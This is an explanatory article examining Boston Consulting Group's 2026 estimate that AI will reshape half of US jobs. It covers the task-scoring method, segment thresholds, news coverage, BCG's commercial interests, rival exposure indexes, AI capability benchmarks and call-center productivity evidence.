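# BCG's estimate that AI will reshape half of US jobs

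## What BCG estimated

On 3 April 2026, the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, published *AI Will Reshape More Jobs Than It Replaces*. Emerson, Kropp and colleagues (2026) estimated that artificial intelligence (AI) will reshape 50% to 55% of US jobs over the next two to three years. They wrote that AI could eliminate 10% to 15% of jobs five years from now, or perhaps later.

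BCG defines a reshaped job as one that remains but in which AI materially changes how people do the work. A vulnerable job is one that BCG's formula counts towards the 10% to 15%. The percentages assume about 165 million US jobs, as BCG noted under the web version. That makes 82.5 to 91 million reshaped jobs by the spring of 2028 or 2029, and 16.5 to 25 million vulnerable jobs in 2031 or later. The two groups do not overlap, because BCG takes out the vulnerable jobs before it counts the reshaped ones.

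### Who wrote it, and for whom

All eight authors are BCG staff with consulting titles ranging from associate to senior partner. The lead author, Greg Emerson, is the firm's global leader of technology and AI investing, according to the notes for BCG's podcast episode *Why Doomsayers Are Wrong About AI Job Loss* (2026). Another author, Julie Bedard, is also a fellow of the BCG Henderson Institute, which published the work.

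The BCG Henderson Institute is BCG's in-house think tank, named after the firm's founder, Bruce Henderson. BCG formed it in 2015 to "drive BCG's innovation agenda", in the words of the institute's own history. Its researchers put out more than 150 publications a year, according to BCG's announcement of a new head (BCG, 2024). By mid-2026 the firm was calling it the BCG Institute, so newer references to the same work may use that name.

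Emerson and colleagues wrote their article for chief executives. It takes fifteen minutes to read and ends with advice on workforce strategy. A box partway through describes the method and includes several of the most important qualifications, but a busy reader could easily skip it.

### Tasks, roles, jobs and unemployment

BCG estimated AI's effect on jobs by starting with the tasks they involve. A task is one work activity, such as looking up a customer's account. A role is a type of work with its own set of responsibilities, such as call center representative. A job is one person's position within a role. BCG's data cover about 1,500 roles, with an average of 110,000 jobs in each. The roles and headcounts come from Revelio Labs, which collects public professional profiles from LinkedIn and elsewhere and weights them to account for workers without one. The breakdown of roles into tasks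 comes from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation.

Much of the wider debate is about exposure, meaning how far AI could affect an occupation's tasks, regardless of whether anyone there uses it or whether it helps workers or replaces them. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, by Edlich and Slok (2026), two economists at the asset manager Apollo, contrasts exposure with observed use. It notes that the first exposure studies relied on O*NET's task descriptions and expert judgment, and covered only which occupations AI could affect. BCG uses a narrower measure of the same kind. Its automation potential is the share of a role's working time spent on tasks BCG judges AI could do. How much of that potential turns into real change depends on adoption, which *Workforce in motion*, by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm McKinsey,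 defines as the deployment of AI and other automation in real work.

Suppose a call center employs ten representatives and AI could do 40% of their work. Their jobs are exposed to AI even if the company never buys the software. If the company does buy it, the representatives might use AI to take more calls or solve harder problems while remaining responsible for the result, which is augmentation. Or AI might handle the routine calls by itself, which is substitution, leaving enough work for six people.

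Suppose the company does cut four jobs. Two of the people who held them retire, one moves to another department, and one looks for work and cannot find it, so the four cuts leave one person unemployed. Unemployed people are those who have no work and are looking for it, so unemployment depends on hiring in the rest of the economy. It can rise even when no existing job disappears, if employers stop hiring graduates.

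Emerson and colleagues wrote that substitution need not shut a worker out of the workforce for good, since people in shrinking roles may move to growing ones with retraining. In *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, a New York Times article that the Oman Observer (2026) reprinted, Casselman wrote that by some estimates as much as 70% of US jobs are in some way exposed to AI, but that this does not mean those workers are about to lose their jobs.

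### The six segments

BCG sorts every role into one of six segments. It first splits the roles at an automation potential of 40%, its average for all US occupations. Roles above 40% account for 43% of jobs, and BCG divides them into four segments based on whether AI would substitute for the worker or augment them, and whether demand is expandable. BCG calls demand expandable if people buy enough more of a product, once AI makes it cheaper, to keep workers employed. It divides the roles below 40% into the other two segments, using a second cutoff at 25%.

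| Segment | What puts a role there | Share of US jobs | Jobs (millions) | Example role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amplified | AI augments, demand can expand | 5% | 8 | Software engineer |
| Rebalanced | AI augments, demand is bounded | 14% | 23 | Content marketer |
| Divergent | AI substitutes, demand can expand | 12% | 20 | Insurance sales agent |
| Substituted | AI substitutes, demand is bounded | 12% | 20 | Call center representative |
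| Enabled | Automation potential of 25% to 40% | 23% | 38 | Lab technician |
| Limited-exposure | Automation potential below 25% | 34% | 56 | Physician |

The shares and examples are BCG's, and the job counts apply those shares to 165 million.

BCG draws the 10% to 15% of jobs that AI could eliminate from the substituted and divergent segments, which together hold 24% of all jobs, and its formula counts only part of each role. The estimate is therefore a different measure from the 12% of jobs in substituted roles. Most call center representatives, for example, could keep their jobs even if their role is substituted, depending on its automation potential. BCG would count those remaining jobs as reshaped.

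BCG also uses "reshaped" for a wide range of changes, so its estimate does not mean that half of American workers will have radically different jobs by 2029. Emerson and colleagues wrote in their opening lines that many employees will face "radically new expectations for how they work and what they produce", which may well be true of a software engineer. But the largest group of reshaped jobs, more than two fifths of the total, is the enabled segment, where BCG expects AI to change how people perform tasks while "not fundamentally altering how work is structured". Its examples are a clinical assistant whose software takes notes during a visit and a lab technician who uses AI to flag odd test results.

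### What the estimate leaves out

In March 2025 the BCG Henderson Institute published an article, which also ran in Fortune (2025), on whether AI would cause mass unemployment. The writers noted that the US had 2.7 times as many jobs in 2024 as in 1964, despite six decades of new technology, but said nobody knows for certain whether AI will follow the same pattern.

Emerson and colleagues wrote that BCG's 2026 analysis "is not intended to be an unemployment forecast". It leaves out inflation, interest rates, trade policy, recessions and geopolitics, any of which can raise or lower employment on its own within five years.

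It also holds AI fixed at the level of the leading models of early 2026. This may be the most consequential exclusion, because how jobs are sorted into segments depends on what AI cannot yet do. BCG put software engineers in the amplified segment because it judged that AI at the time could write code but could not take over system design and architectural judgment. BCG wrote that if AI came to do open-ended work that needs judgment, consistently and by itself, the mix of roles "would shift materially" and the framework would need revision.

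BCG's estimate includes self-driving vehicles, because companies already run them commercially, but leaves out other robotics, which BCG expects to spread too slowly to matter in the near term. This omission helps explain why a third of all jobs are in the limited-exposure segment.

BCG's 10% to 15% allows for extra demand within divergent roles but not for new jobs that appear elsewhere, so it is not a forecast of how far total employment will fall. Emerson and colleagues expected AI to create an "unspecified but meaningful number" of new jobs. Kropp, the second author, said it was unclear what they would be and asked whether anyone had foreseen the job of social media influencer when social media arrived, according to CBS News' *AI will affect more than half of all U.S. jobs*.

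BCG stated that its model cannot solve for the speed at which companies adopt AI, yet it attached dates to both figures. In the article's first sentence, BCG wrote that AI "will" reshape half of US jobs. In the method box, it wrote that AI "could" do so and that the results reflect "potential exposure under current AI capabilities". The more cautious wording better describes what BCG calculated.

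### How news reports changed it

Casselman's article, published the same day as the report, closely matched it. He wrote that AI would reshape more than half of US jobs in two to three years and replace far fewer, but he gave no date for the losses. He quoted Emerson's explanation that full replacement is slower because it is harder to carry out.

Most other outlets gave a time frame. CBS News reported that AI could replace 10% to 15% of jobs "over the next five years", and FOX 29's *AI expected to reshape most jobs, not replace them*, which drew on CBS, repeated the phrase. That wording makes 2031 the deadline for losses on that scale, whereas BCG's "Five years from now—or perhaps further in the future" makes it the earliest likely date. If only 5% of jobs had gone by 2031, the estimate would be wrong as CBS reported it but could still prove right as BCG wrote it.

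The journalists are not wholly to blame, though. BCG's method box places the vulnerable jobs "over the next four to five years", which contradicts the main text. Five days after publication, BCG's chief executive, Christoph Schweizer, sent out a newsletter, *AI and the Changing Face of Work* (2026), which stated, "In five years, 10% to 15% could be eliminated". This summary omitted the hedge about a later date, and it went out before most of the coverage appeared.

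Other changes came from the outlets themselves:

- CBS News reported that BCG had examined the tasks of 1,500 "jobs". These were roles, and they contain 165 million jobs.
- FOX 29 called the report global, although it covers only the United States. To its credit, the station kept BCG's caveat that the analysis does not predict exact job losses.
- In Morocco World News, Moho Amer (2026), in *AI Set to Reshape Up to 55% of Jobs in the US*, gave only the top of each range: up to 55% of jobs reshaped and up to 15% eliminated within five years.
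- A Korean outlet went the other way with Asia Business Daily's *Job Losses in the AI Era Will Be Limited to 10%*, a headline that turns the bottom of the range into a ceiling. The article also listed the speed of adoption among the things BCG had calculated, when BCG had said that its model could not.
- The trade site Forkast dated the report to 31 July 2026. BCG's press page has it under 3 April.

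The same two ranges were presented as alarming in one country and reassuring in another. BCG has leaned towards reassurance. According to the notes to its June podcast, Emerson argues that fears of mass unemployment are overblown and that AI will reshape "three to four times more jobs than it replaces". The published ranges allow a ratio from 3.3 to 5.5, so his figure fits the higher end of the estimated job losses. The analysis leaves out the wider economy and the number of new jobs, so it cannot show whether fears of mass unemployment are overblown or justified.

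### BCG's interest in the answer

BCG sells help with the changes it forecasts. AI services brought in 25% of its 2025 revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Consulting Group Says AI Work Brought 25% of 2025 Revenue* (2026). That is about $3.6 billion of its $14.4 billion total. BCG (2026) reported that AI and technology services together made up over 40% of revenue and that AI services grew by 25% in the year. If the term "AI services" covers the same work in both sources, that work accounted for about $0.7 billion of the firm's $0.9 billion revenue growth.

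It also has partnerships with the companies that supply the AI:

- **OpenAI, February 2026.** The deal came less than six weeks before the report. BCG joined alongside McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini, as reported by Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini*.
- **Google Cloud, April 2026.** BCG (2026) announced joint projects to install AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task of many steps by themselves. BCG gets early access to Google's Gemini models. Customer service is among the uses, and call center work is BCG's standard example of a substituted role.
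- **Microsoft, November 2026.** BCG described this collaboration as "backed by joint investment from both organizations".

BCG also uses "reshape", the report's main verb, to sell its services. BCG's page about its OpenAI partnership lists "reshaping core workflows" as an aim, and the phrase is a heading on its page about its work with Microsoft. Schweizer told The Wall Street Journal that BCG helps companies "reshape functions or the entire company", redesign workflows and train their staff. He described the need for help with AI as close to infinite.

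All this gives BCG a reason to prefer a high figure for reshaped jobs, since every such job is a candidate for redesign and training. It may also have influenced which question the firm studied and which of the two numbers it put first. The incentive is less clear for the vulnerable jobs. A high figure could sell cost-cutting projects, but a low one makes AI easier for a client's employees to accept, and Emerson and colleagues warned executives that talk of displacement reduces the motivation to learn.

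Whether 50% to 55% is too high depends on BCG's published choices, such as the 40% and 25% cutoffs, and on how well the estimate matches what employers do. BCG's incentive and its accounts don't settle the question. There is some evidence that BCG believes its forecast, though the forecast could still be wrong. Schweizer said that on three quarters of the firm's largest AI projects, part of the fee now depends on the client's results, so BCG loses money if AI changes less than it promised.

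A similar forecast from McKinsey would not remove the problem either, because McKinsey joined the same OpenAI program as BCG on the same day. Agreement with employment records that neither firm produces would be stronger evidence.

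## Scoring which tasks AI can do

BCG's calculation starts with a list of tasks for each of its 1,500 roles and a judgment, task by task, of whether the AI of early 2026 could do the work. Emerson and colleagues counted a task as automatable if it met five criteria:

1. It needs no significant physical presence or manual work from a person.
2. It takes no substantial emotional intelligence, negotiation or complex judgment about other people.
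3. It has enough structure that nobody has to deal with excessive ambiguity or reason in an open-ended way.
4. An AI agent can observe or get hold of the data it requires.
5. Rules determine the outcome, and those rules come from documentation, precedents or established procedures.

BCG's wording implies that a task must meet all five criteria, so a task that fails any of them is excluded even if AI could do most of it. The role's automation potential is the total working time spent on the tasks that pass.

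Take a claims clerk at an insurance company. The tasks and time shares below are invented, and so are the verdicts.

| Task | Share of working time (invented) | Automatable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enter the details of new claims | 20% | Yes |
| Check simple claims against the policy | 10% | Yes |
| Decide claims that the policy does not clearly cover | 20% | No, too ambiguous (criterion 3) |
| Negotiate settlements by phone | 25% | No, needs negotiation (criterion 2) |
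| Inspect damaged property | 25% | No, physical (criterion 1) |

The clerk's automation potential is 20% + 10% = 30%, which puts the role in the enabled segment. If a second rater thinks AI can also decide the unclear claims, because most of them resemble an earlier case, the role's score rises to 50%. That is above the 40% line, so BCG would go on to ask whether AI replaces the clerk or assists her. Some of these jobs could then count as vulnerable, which none could at 30%, even though the clerk's work is the same.

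A single task rarely takes up a fifth of a worker's time. O*NET lists 18,796 task-occupation pairs across 923 occupations, or about 20 tasks per occupation. But a rater who reads a criterion leniently will probably do so wherever it comes up, and four tasks that each take 5% of the time affect a role's score as much as one that takes 20%.

### The lines at 25% and 40%

BCG set its main cutoff at 40% automation potential because that is the average across all US occupations and because, it said, redesigning roles and organizations "becomes a stronger business case" beyond that point. BCG carried the 43% of jobs above the cutoff into the rest of its analysis. It described the other 57% as depending heavily on physical presence, hands-on work or sustained contact with people.

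The average is an odd place for this line. It separates the roles AI can do more of than usual from the rest. But a company deciding whether to reorganize a department needs to know how much AI can do there, which doesn't depend on the national average. Suppose AI improved enough to add 20 points to every role's score, raising the average from 40% to 60%. If BCG moved its line up with the average, the same 43% of jobs would lie above it, even though AI could do more in every role. If BCG kept the line at 40%, many more jobs would lie above it.

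The business case would be a better reason, because it ties the line to what redesign costs and saves, but BCG cited no cost data or client cases for it. It would also be quite a coincidence if redesign started saving more than it costs at exactly the average score.

BCG gives even less justification for the lower threshold, 25%. It says only that above this level, AI affects enough tasks to alter a worker's day-to-day responsibilities. Yet this threshold separates the enabled jobs, which BCG counts as reshaped, from the limited-exposure jobs, which it does not, even though a role at 26% and a role at 24% may differ by only a few minutes of paperwork a day.

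### Who or what did the scoring

BCG did not disclose who applied the five criteria. It could have been consultants, outside experts or a language model. If every role has its own list of about 20 tasks, BCG had to score some 30,000 tasks, so a language model seems likely, though this is a guess. BCG also did not report checking whether the scores were consistent, for example by having two raters score the same tasks and counting how often they agreed.

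Three of the criteria depend on words of degree ("significant", "substantial", "excessive"), which raters interpret differently. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) measured how much raters differ. They gave seven AI models the same instructions and had each rate every O*NET task on a scale from 0 to 1. On the tasks used to compare the models, the strictest model's average rating was 0.205 and the most lenient model's was 0.369.

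The scores also depended on the instructions. When the researchers gave the models news and research passages, facts about the workplace, and a procedure for breaking each task into parts, the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 69 million to 39 million.

The order of occupations varies less between raters than their scores do. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) compares nine AI raters by how well their scores predict which workers say they use AI software. Workers in a high-exposure occupation (75th percentile) were 19 to 25 percentage points more likely to say they use it than workers in a low-exposure one (25th percentile), depending on the rater, so all nine raters found a similar pattern. BCG's ranking of roles is therefore probably more reliable than its count of jobs above 40%, because a rater that scores every role slightly too high doesn't change the ranking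 but does push more roles over the line.

Outsiders can't check how BCG scored each role because it published no list of the scores. It named a few example roles for each segment and plotted the rest as bubbles on a chart.

### Time, headcounts and drivers

Another weakness is that BCG wrote that it applied the share of time spent on each task, but gave no source for those shares. O*NET does not record how many hours workers spend on each task. Its surveys cover whether a task is relevant to the job and how often the worker does it, so researchers have to convert the answers into time. Mouchel and colleagues used a formula that turns relevance and frequency into shares that add up to 100%. Economists at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had Claude estimate the time instead. A task done for five minutes a day and a task that fills every Friday would get very different weights depending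 on the method.

BCG also had to match O*NET's 923 occupations to about 1,500 Revelio Labs roles, so some roles must share a task list unless BCG adapted the lists in a way it did not explain. Two roles with the same task list and time shares get the same score even if the work differs.

Revelio's headcounts may overstate the number of office jobs, because a marketing manager has more reason to keep a LinkedIn page than a dishwasher or a farmhand. If Revelio's weights do not fully correct for the missing profiles, the 43% will be too high. BCG gave no estimate of the remaining error. It said it studied only the US because Revelio's data are more comprehensive there than for other countries.

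BCG included autonomous driving in its analysis, although its first criterion excludes physical work and steering a truck is physical work. Self-driving software removes the need for a person in the cab, but a robot that cooks or cleans would also replace a person, and BCG left those robots out. BCG has a sensible commercial reason for making driving an exception, but the exception isn't in its criteria, and it did not report how many driving jobs are affected or how it scored them.

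The exception probably adds jobs that the rest of the method would have missed. Across 332 occupations, *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) finds that jobs more exposed to robots tend to be less exposed to language models.

### Other ways to score the same tasks

BCG's list of criteria is one of many attempts to measure what work AI can do. Felten, Raj and Seamans produced one of the standard indexes in 2021, before ChatGPT. They scored abilities rather than tasks. They estimated how far progress in AI applied to human abilities such as understanding speech, then scored each occupation by how much it relies on those abilities. Researchers still use their index, and *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of exposure and working conditions, uses it as one of its two main measures. But it can rank occupations very differently from newer indexes. The scores in *A theory-based AI automation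 exposure index* (2025) agree closely with those of newer indexes based on language models, but correlate negatively with those of Felten, Raj and Seamans.

The newer standard comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. A task scores 1 if the model can do that by itself, 0.5 if it would need extra software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. GPT-4 gave 13.5% of tasks a score of 1 and 41.4% a score of 0.5.

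Halving the time a task takes is an easier test for AI to pass than BCG's. If AI drafts a contract and a lawyer corrects it, she might finish in half the time, but the task could still fail BCG's criteria because it needs open-ended reasoning.

A third approach is to look at what people already do with AI. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, matched records of Claude use to O*NET tasks. It counted a task as covered if Eloundou and colleagues had rated it feasible and it appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude. It gave full weight to uses in which Claude did the work and half weight to those in which Claude helped a person.

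The gap between possible and actual use was large. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could speed up 94% of the work, according to the Eloundou scores, but use of Claude covered 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. About 30% of workers had no coverage at all, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards.

Low use does not prove that AI can't do a task. Massenkoff and McCrory gave the example of authorizing drug refills, which a language model could plausibly speed up but which they had never seen Claude do. The law may forbid it, a pharmacy's software may not allow it, or people may use another company's AI. Use on one platform is therefore better as a lower bound on what AI can do. BCG measured potential, so its scores ought to be higher than scores based on use.

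Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 Claude users in the spring and asked what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely by itself. Their answers were generally higher than observed use and lower than the theoretical scores. People with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than those of people in their first year. BCG gives everyone in a role the same score, so it would miss a difference of that size between a junior and a senior employee. However, about 30% of the respondents worked in computing and mathematics, which account for 4% of US jobs, so the sample was far from typical.

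### How far the measures agree

A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The first two rows below come from *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which scores tasks by whether AI could learn them through trial and error. The other two come from the MIT study.

| Scores compared | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* and Eloundou, all tasks | 0.91 to 0.92 |
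| The same two, without the physical tasks | 0.38 to 0.43 |
| Mouchel and colleagues, version fitted to Claude use, and Eloundou, by occupation | 0.85 |
| Eloundou and four versions of the MIT index, each against observed Claude use, by occupation | 0.60 to 0.69 |

The drop between the first two rows matters most for BCG. The indexes agree very well overall because physical tasks, such as bricklaying, score low on all of them. Most of that agreement disappears when physical tasks are excluded. Almost any rater would therefore probably apply BCG's first criterion in the same way. The other four criteria determine which office tasks AI can do, and careful researchers disagree about those. Most of the 43% of jobs above BCG's line are office jobs.

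Observed use gives the scores only modest support. According to Massenkoff and McCrory, 97% of observed Claude use falls on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated feasible. GPT-4 had rated only about 55% of tasks feasible, so the scores clearly carry information. They are much worse at telling one feasible task from another. Mouchel and colleagues checked whether, among the tasks GPT-4 had rated feasible, it gave higher scores to the ones people use Claude for. GPT-4's scores put a randomly chosen used task above a randomly chosen unused one 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

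The last row of the table also makes the theoretical scores look slightly better than they are. Anthropic's measure sets a task to zero if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as not feasible, no matter how many people use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* therefore warns against treating such a hybrid score as independent evidence of adoption.

The Eloundou scores give half credit to tasks that need extra software, and this choice affects the results more than the choice of index does. The data give no basis for setting the credit at half. Mouchel and colleagues varied it and recalculated how many US workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5. The number was 5.5 million with no credit, 36.2 million with half credit, and 74.1 million with full credit, a range of about 4% to 57% of the workers covered.

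BCG faced the same choice in its fourth criterion, under which the data must be "observable or available to an agentic AI system". A hospital's billing records are available to an AI agent only once the hospital connects them, and BCG did not say whether such records count before then. Its average suggests that they do. GPT-4 rated 13.5% of tasks as ones where a language model by itself could halve the time, while tasks that AI can do take up 40% of the time in BCG's average role. The MIT figures also suggest that BCG counted unconnected data. In the version that uses workplace context and no Claude data, they imply that AI could halve the time on roughly 37% to 43% of tasks, if those that need new software count in full.

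That puts BCG's 40% within the normal range for this kind of research, provided that companies build the connections. But BCG's test is stricter and should give a lower number, since a task must be suitable for AI to do, not just to speed up. The comparison is not exact, because BCG weights tasks by time and includes driving, but it suggests that BCG's raters were somewhat lenient.

The differences are larger for single occupations. BCG put physicians in the limited-exposure segment, below 25%. Eloundou and colleagues gave general pediatricians a score of 0.48. Pediatricians score only 0.05 on the newer MIT index, which was fitted to Claude use, and this is consistent with BCG's low rating. Paralegals score higher on the MIT index (0.86) than they did in Eloundou and colleagues' study (0.53).

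### What AI has learned to do since

BCG's criteria describe the AI of early 2026, and AI has improved a lot since. Such criteria can go out of date quickly. The Eloundou scores, for example, assumed a language model that could take in up to 2,000 words at a time and had no access to recent facts.

BCG said it would revisit its framework if AI systems "consistently perform open-ended, judgment-intensive tasks autonomously at human-level proficiency". Several tests published by the end of November 2026 are relevant to that condition.

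The Remote Labor Index comes closest to ordinary paid work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real projects by freelancers on the website Upwork, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and web applications. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, an AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Human reviewers then compare the result with a professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

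In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. The record then rose to about 4%, and by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. On 9 November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, stood at about 21%. (That 41.3% is a share of finished projects and has no connection with BCG's 40% line.)

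This is fast progress on work that BCG's third criterion would often exclude. Designing a building from a client's brief is open-ended, and the agents do it without help. But the best model still failed on almost 59% of the projects, so it is not yet consistent. Freelance projects are also easier to hand over to AI than most jobs, because the client has already written down what they want, while an employee often has to work that out by talking to people.

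METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures how long a task AI can complete. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The best model in March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons would have grown roughly fourfold between BCG's report in April and METR's update on 20 November.

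The exact horizon is less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The definition also allows a model to fail half the tasks at its horizon length, a failure rate an employer would not accept from a person.

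METR's tasks are mostly in software, and a computer can check the answers to most of them. METR also tried a few tasks that depend on judgment, and models did worse on those, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These examples are narrow, but they are much closer to what BCG meant by judgment than a coding problem with a known answer.

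The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. In February, one of its researchers had tried to hand over his tasks to AI, which failed at all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that by October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A follow-up on newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee.

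So AI had not met BCG's condition by the end of November 2026. It can do open-ended work by itself, and on some projects it matches a professional, but not consistently, and it seems weakest where judgment matters most. Still, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months leaves little reason to assume the condition will stay unmet for the two to five years BCG's estimate covers.

BCG's task scores can also go out of date well before AI can handle judgment-heavy work in general, because raters assess one task at a time. If AI became reliable at deciding the unclear claims, the claims clerk's role would go from 30% to 50%, even if she still did the negotiating and inspections. Many desk roles have a task like this. If BCG applied the same five criteria to the models of November 2026, it would probably score those roles higher than it did in April.

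## Deciding whether AI replaces or assists the worker

A score above 40% does not by itself put a role at risk in BCG's model. Emerson and colleagues then scored each such role as a whole on two scales to judge whether AI would substitute for the people in it or augment them.

| Scale | Low score: AI tends to substitute | High score: AI tends to augment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human interaction and judgment | Routine contact, little need to persuade, objective criteria decide the outcome | The worker reads emotional and social cues, and the outcome depends on trust and context |
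| Process structure and repeatability | The same steps each time, with clear inputs and outputs | Open-ended problems and frequent exceptions that need an expert |

(The name of the second scale is confusing, because a highly structured process gets a low score.)

BCG judged that AI would substitute for workers in roles that make up 24% of US jobs and augment them in roles that make up 19%. For a role with 100,000 jobs, an automation potential of 50% and limited demand for what it produces, BCG's formula counts 50,000 jobs as vulnerable if BCG decides that AI substitutes for the workers, and none if it decides that AI augments them. The formula has no category in between, although many real roles are probably a mixture.

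BCG's method box gives no units or cutoff for the two scales, and no rule for a role that scores low on one and high on the other. BCG could have put debt collectors in either group, for example, because they work from a script and a fixed legal procedure but spend the day negotiating with people who don't want to pay.

BCG put insurance sales agents in the divergent segment, where AI substitutes for workers, but that label seems to fit their assistants better. A low interaction score is meant for roles with minimal need for persuasion, and persuading people is most of a sales agent's job. BCG's explanation covers finding promising customers, producing quotes and comparing policies, which it said entry-level employees or sales assistants often do.

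### Asking the same questions twice

The two scales largely repeat the criteria BCG had already applied to tasks. A task passed only if it required no "substantial emotional intelligence, negotiation, or complex interpersonal judgment", and a role scores high on human interaction if it requires the same things, with "significant" in place of "substantial". The process scale repeats the criteria on structure and rules in much the same way.

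BCG's task scores partly determine whether it concludes that AI will replace or assist the worker. If a role has an automation potential of 90%, BCG has already judged that the tasks filling 90% of the working time involve little negotiation or ambiguity, so at most a tenth of the work can involve much of either. BCG will almost certainly classify that role under substitution.

The second step can add more information when a role is closer to the 40% line, because more of its tasks have failed and they may have failed for different reasons. For example, a stockroom clerk and a mortgage adviser might both score 60% because each spends 60% of the day on paperwork. The clerk spends the rest of the day moving boxes, while the adviser spends it calming nervous buyers and haggling with lenders. Their automation potential is the same, but on BCG's two scales the clerk would probably fall under substitution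 and the adviser under augmentation.

Judging the whole role can also account for how important each task is, which counting working hours can't. A lawyer may spend only 5% of her month in court, but if she is bad at it she loses her clients.

The most useful new question is whether the work can be divided, which BCG raised only in its examples. It wrote that a call center's workflow can be "clearly bifurcated" between AI and people, but that a software engineer's work "cannot be cleanly divided". A role might consist entirely of structured tasks that are so intertwined that handing half of them to AI would take longer than doing them without it. None of the five task criteria covers this, and neither scale measures it directly, so it is unclear how much divisibility affected BCG's verdicts on other roles.

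The overlap also makes scoring errors worse. In the invented example of the claims clerk, the lenient reading that puts her role above the 40% line also makes her work look more structured, which makes the role more likely to count as substitution. An independent second test might have caught the mistake.

### Why BCG expects fewer call center workers

Call centers are the best place to check BCG's judgments about whether AI replaces or assists workers, because BCG named them as a clear case of substitution and the evidence about them is unusually good. Emerson and colleagues argued that much of a representative's work consists of looking up accounts, explaining policies and following troubleshooting scripts. Once AI can reliably handle such inquiries from start to finish, it can take the first contact and pass exceptions to people. Some representatives could move into customer relationship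 work, but BCG expected employment in the role to decline.

The argument also holds only if the number of calls stays roughly fixed. BCG reasoned that this number depends mainly on how many customers a company has and how often they need help. In his April newsletter, BCG's chief executive added that people are unlikely to call much more often just because the wait is shorter.

To estimate how many jobs are vulnerable in a substituted role, BCG multiplies the number of jobs by the role's automation potential. It counts more than 40% of call center representatives' jobs as vulnerable, though it did not publish the role's exact score.

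### What happened when support agents got an AI assistant

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the best-known study of AI in this occupation, examined a tool that assists workers. The study followed 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company and its subcontractors. The tool, built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it to different agents at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet.

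Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. They finished each chat sooner, handled more chats at once, and resolved a slightly larger share of them. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more issues per hour, and agents with two months in the job did as well with the tool as agents with over six months did without it. But the most skilled agents barely got faster, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

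BCG expects AI to handle routine questions in call centers and people to handle the exceptions. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI helped agents most with relatively rare problems, perhaps because they already knew how to solve the common ones. When the software went down, agents who had used it still worked faster than before they had it, so they had apparently learned from it. New agents were also less likely to quit if they had the software.

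The 15% may not carry over to other call centers. *Generative AI at Work* covers one company's technical support for businesses. Those conversations are relatively long and complex, as *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, points out. The Alibaba study also has evidence that AI can disrupt how top agents work. The assistant in the American study dates from before the spring of 2023, so it was far weaker than 2026 systems.

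Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on the company's overall demand for labor and wrote that their study was not designed to measure effects on total employment. They thought employers might hire more novices, now that novices were more productive, or look for AI that could replace agents altogether.

### How assistance can still cut jobs

A tool can help every worker and still reduce the number an employer needs. Suppose 1,000 agents each resolve two issues an hour, or 2,000 in total, and AI raises each agent's output by 15%, to 2.3 issues an hour. If customers still bring 2,000 issues an hour, the company needs about 870 agents (2,000 ÷ 2.3). AI has not taken over any conversations, and by BCG's definitions it augments all the agents, but the company needs 13% fewer of them.

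If output per worker rises by a fraction *g* and total output stays the same, the number of workers needed falls by *g* ÷ (1 + *g*). The reduction is 23% for a team of novices whose output rises by 30%, and close to zero for a team of top agents.

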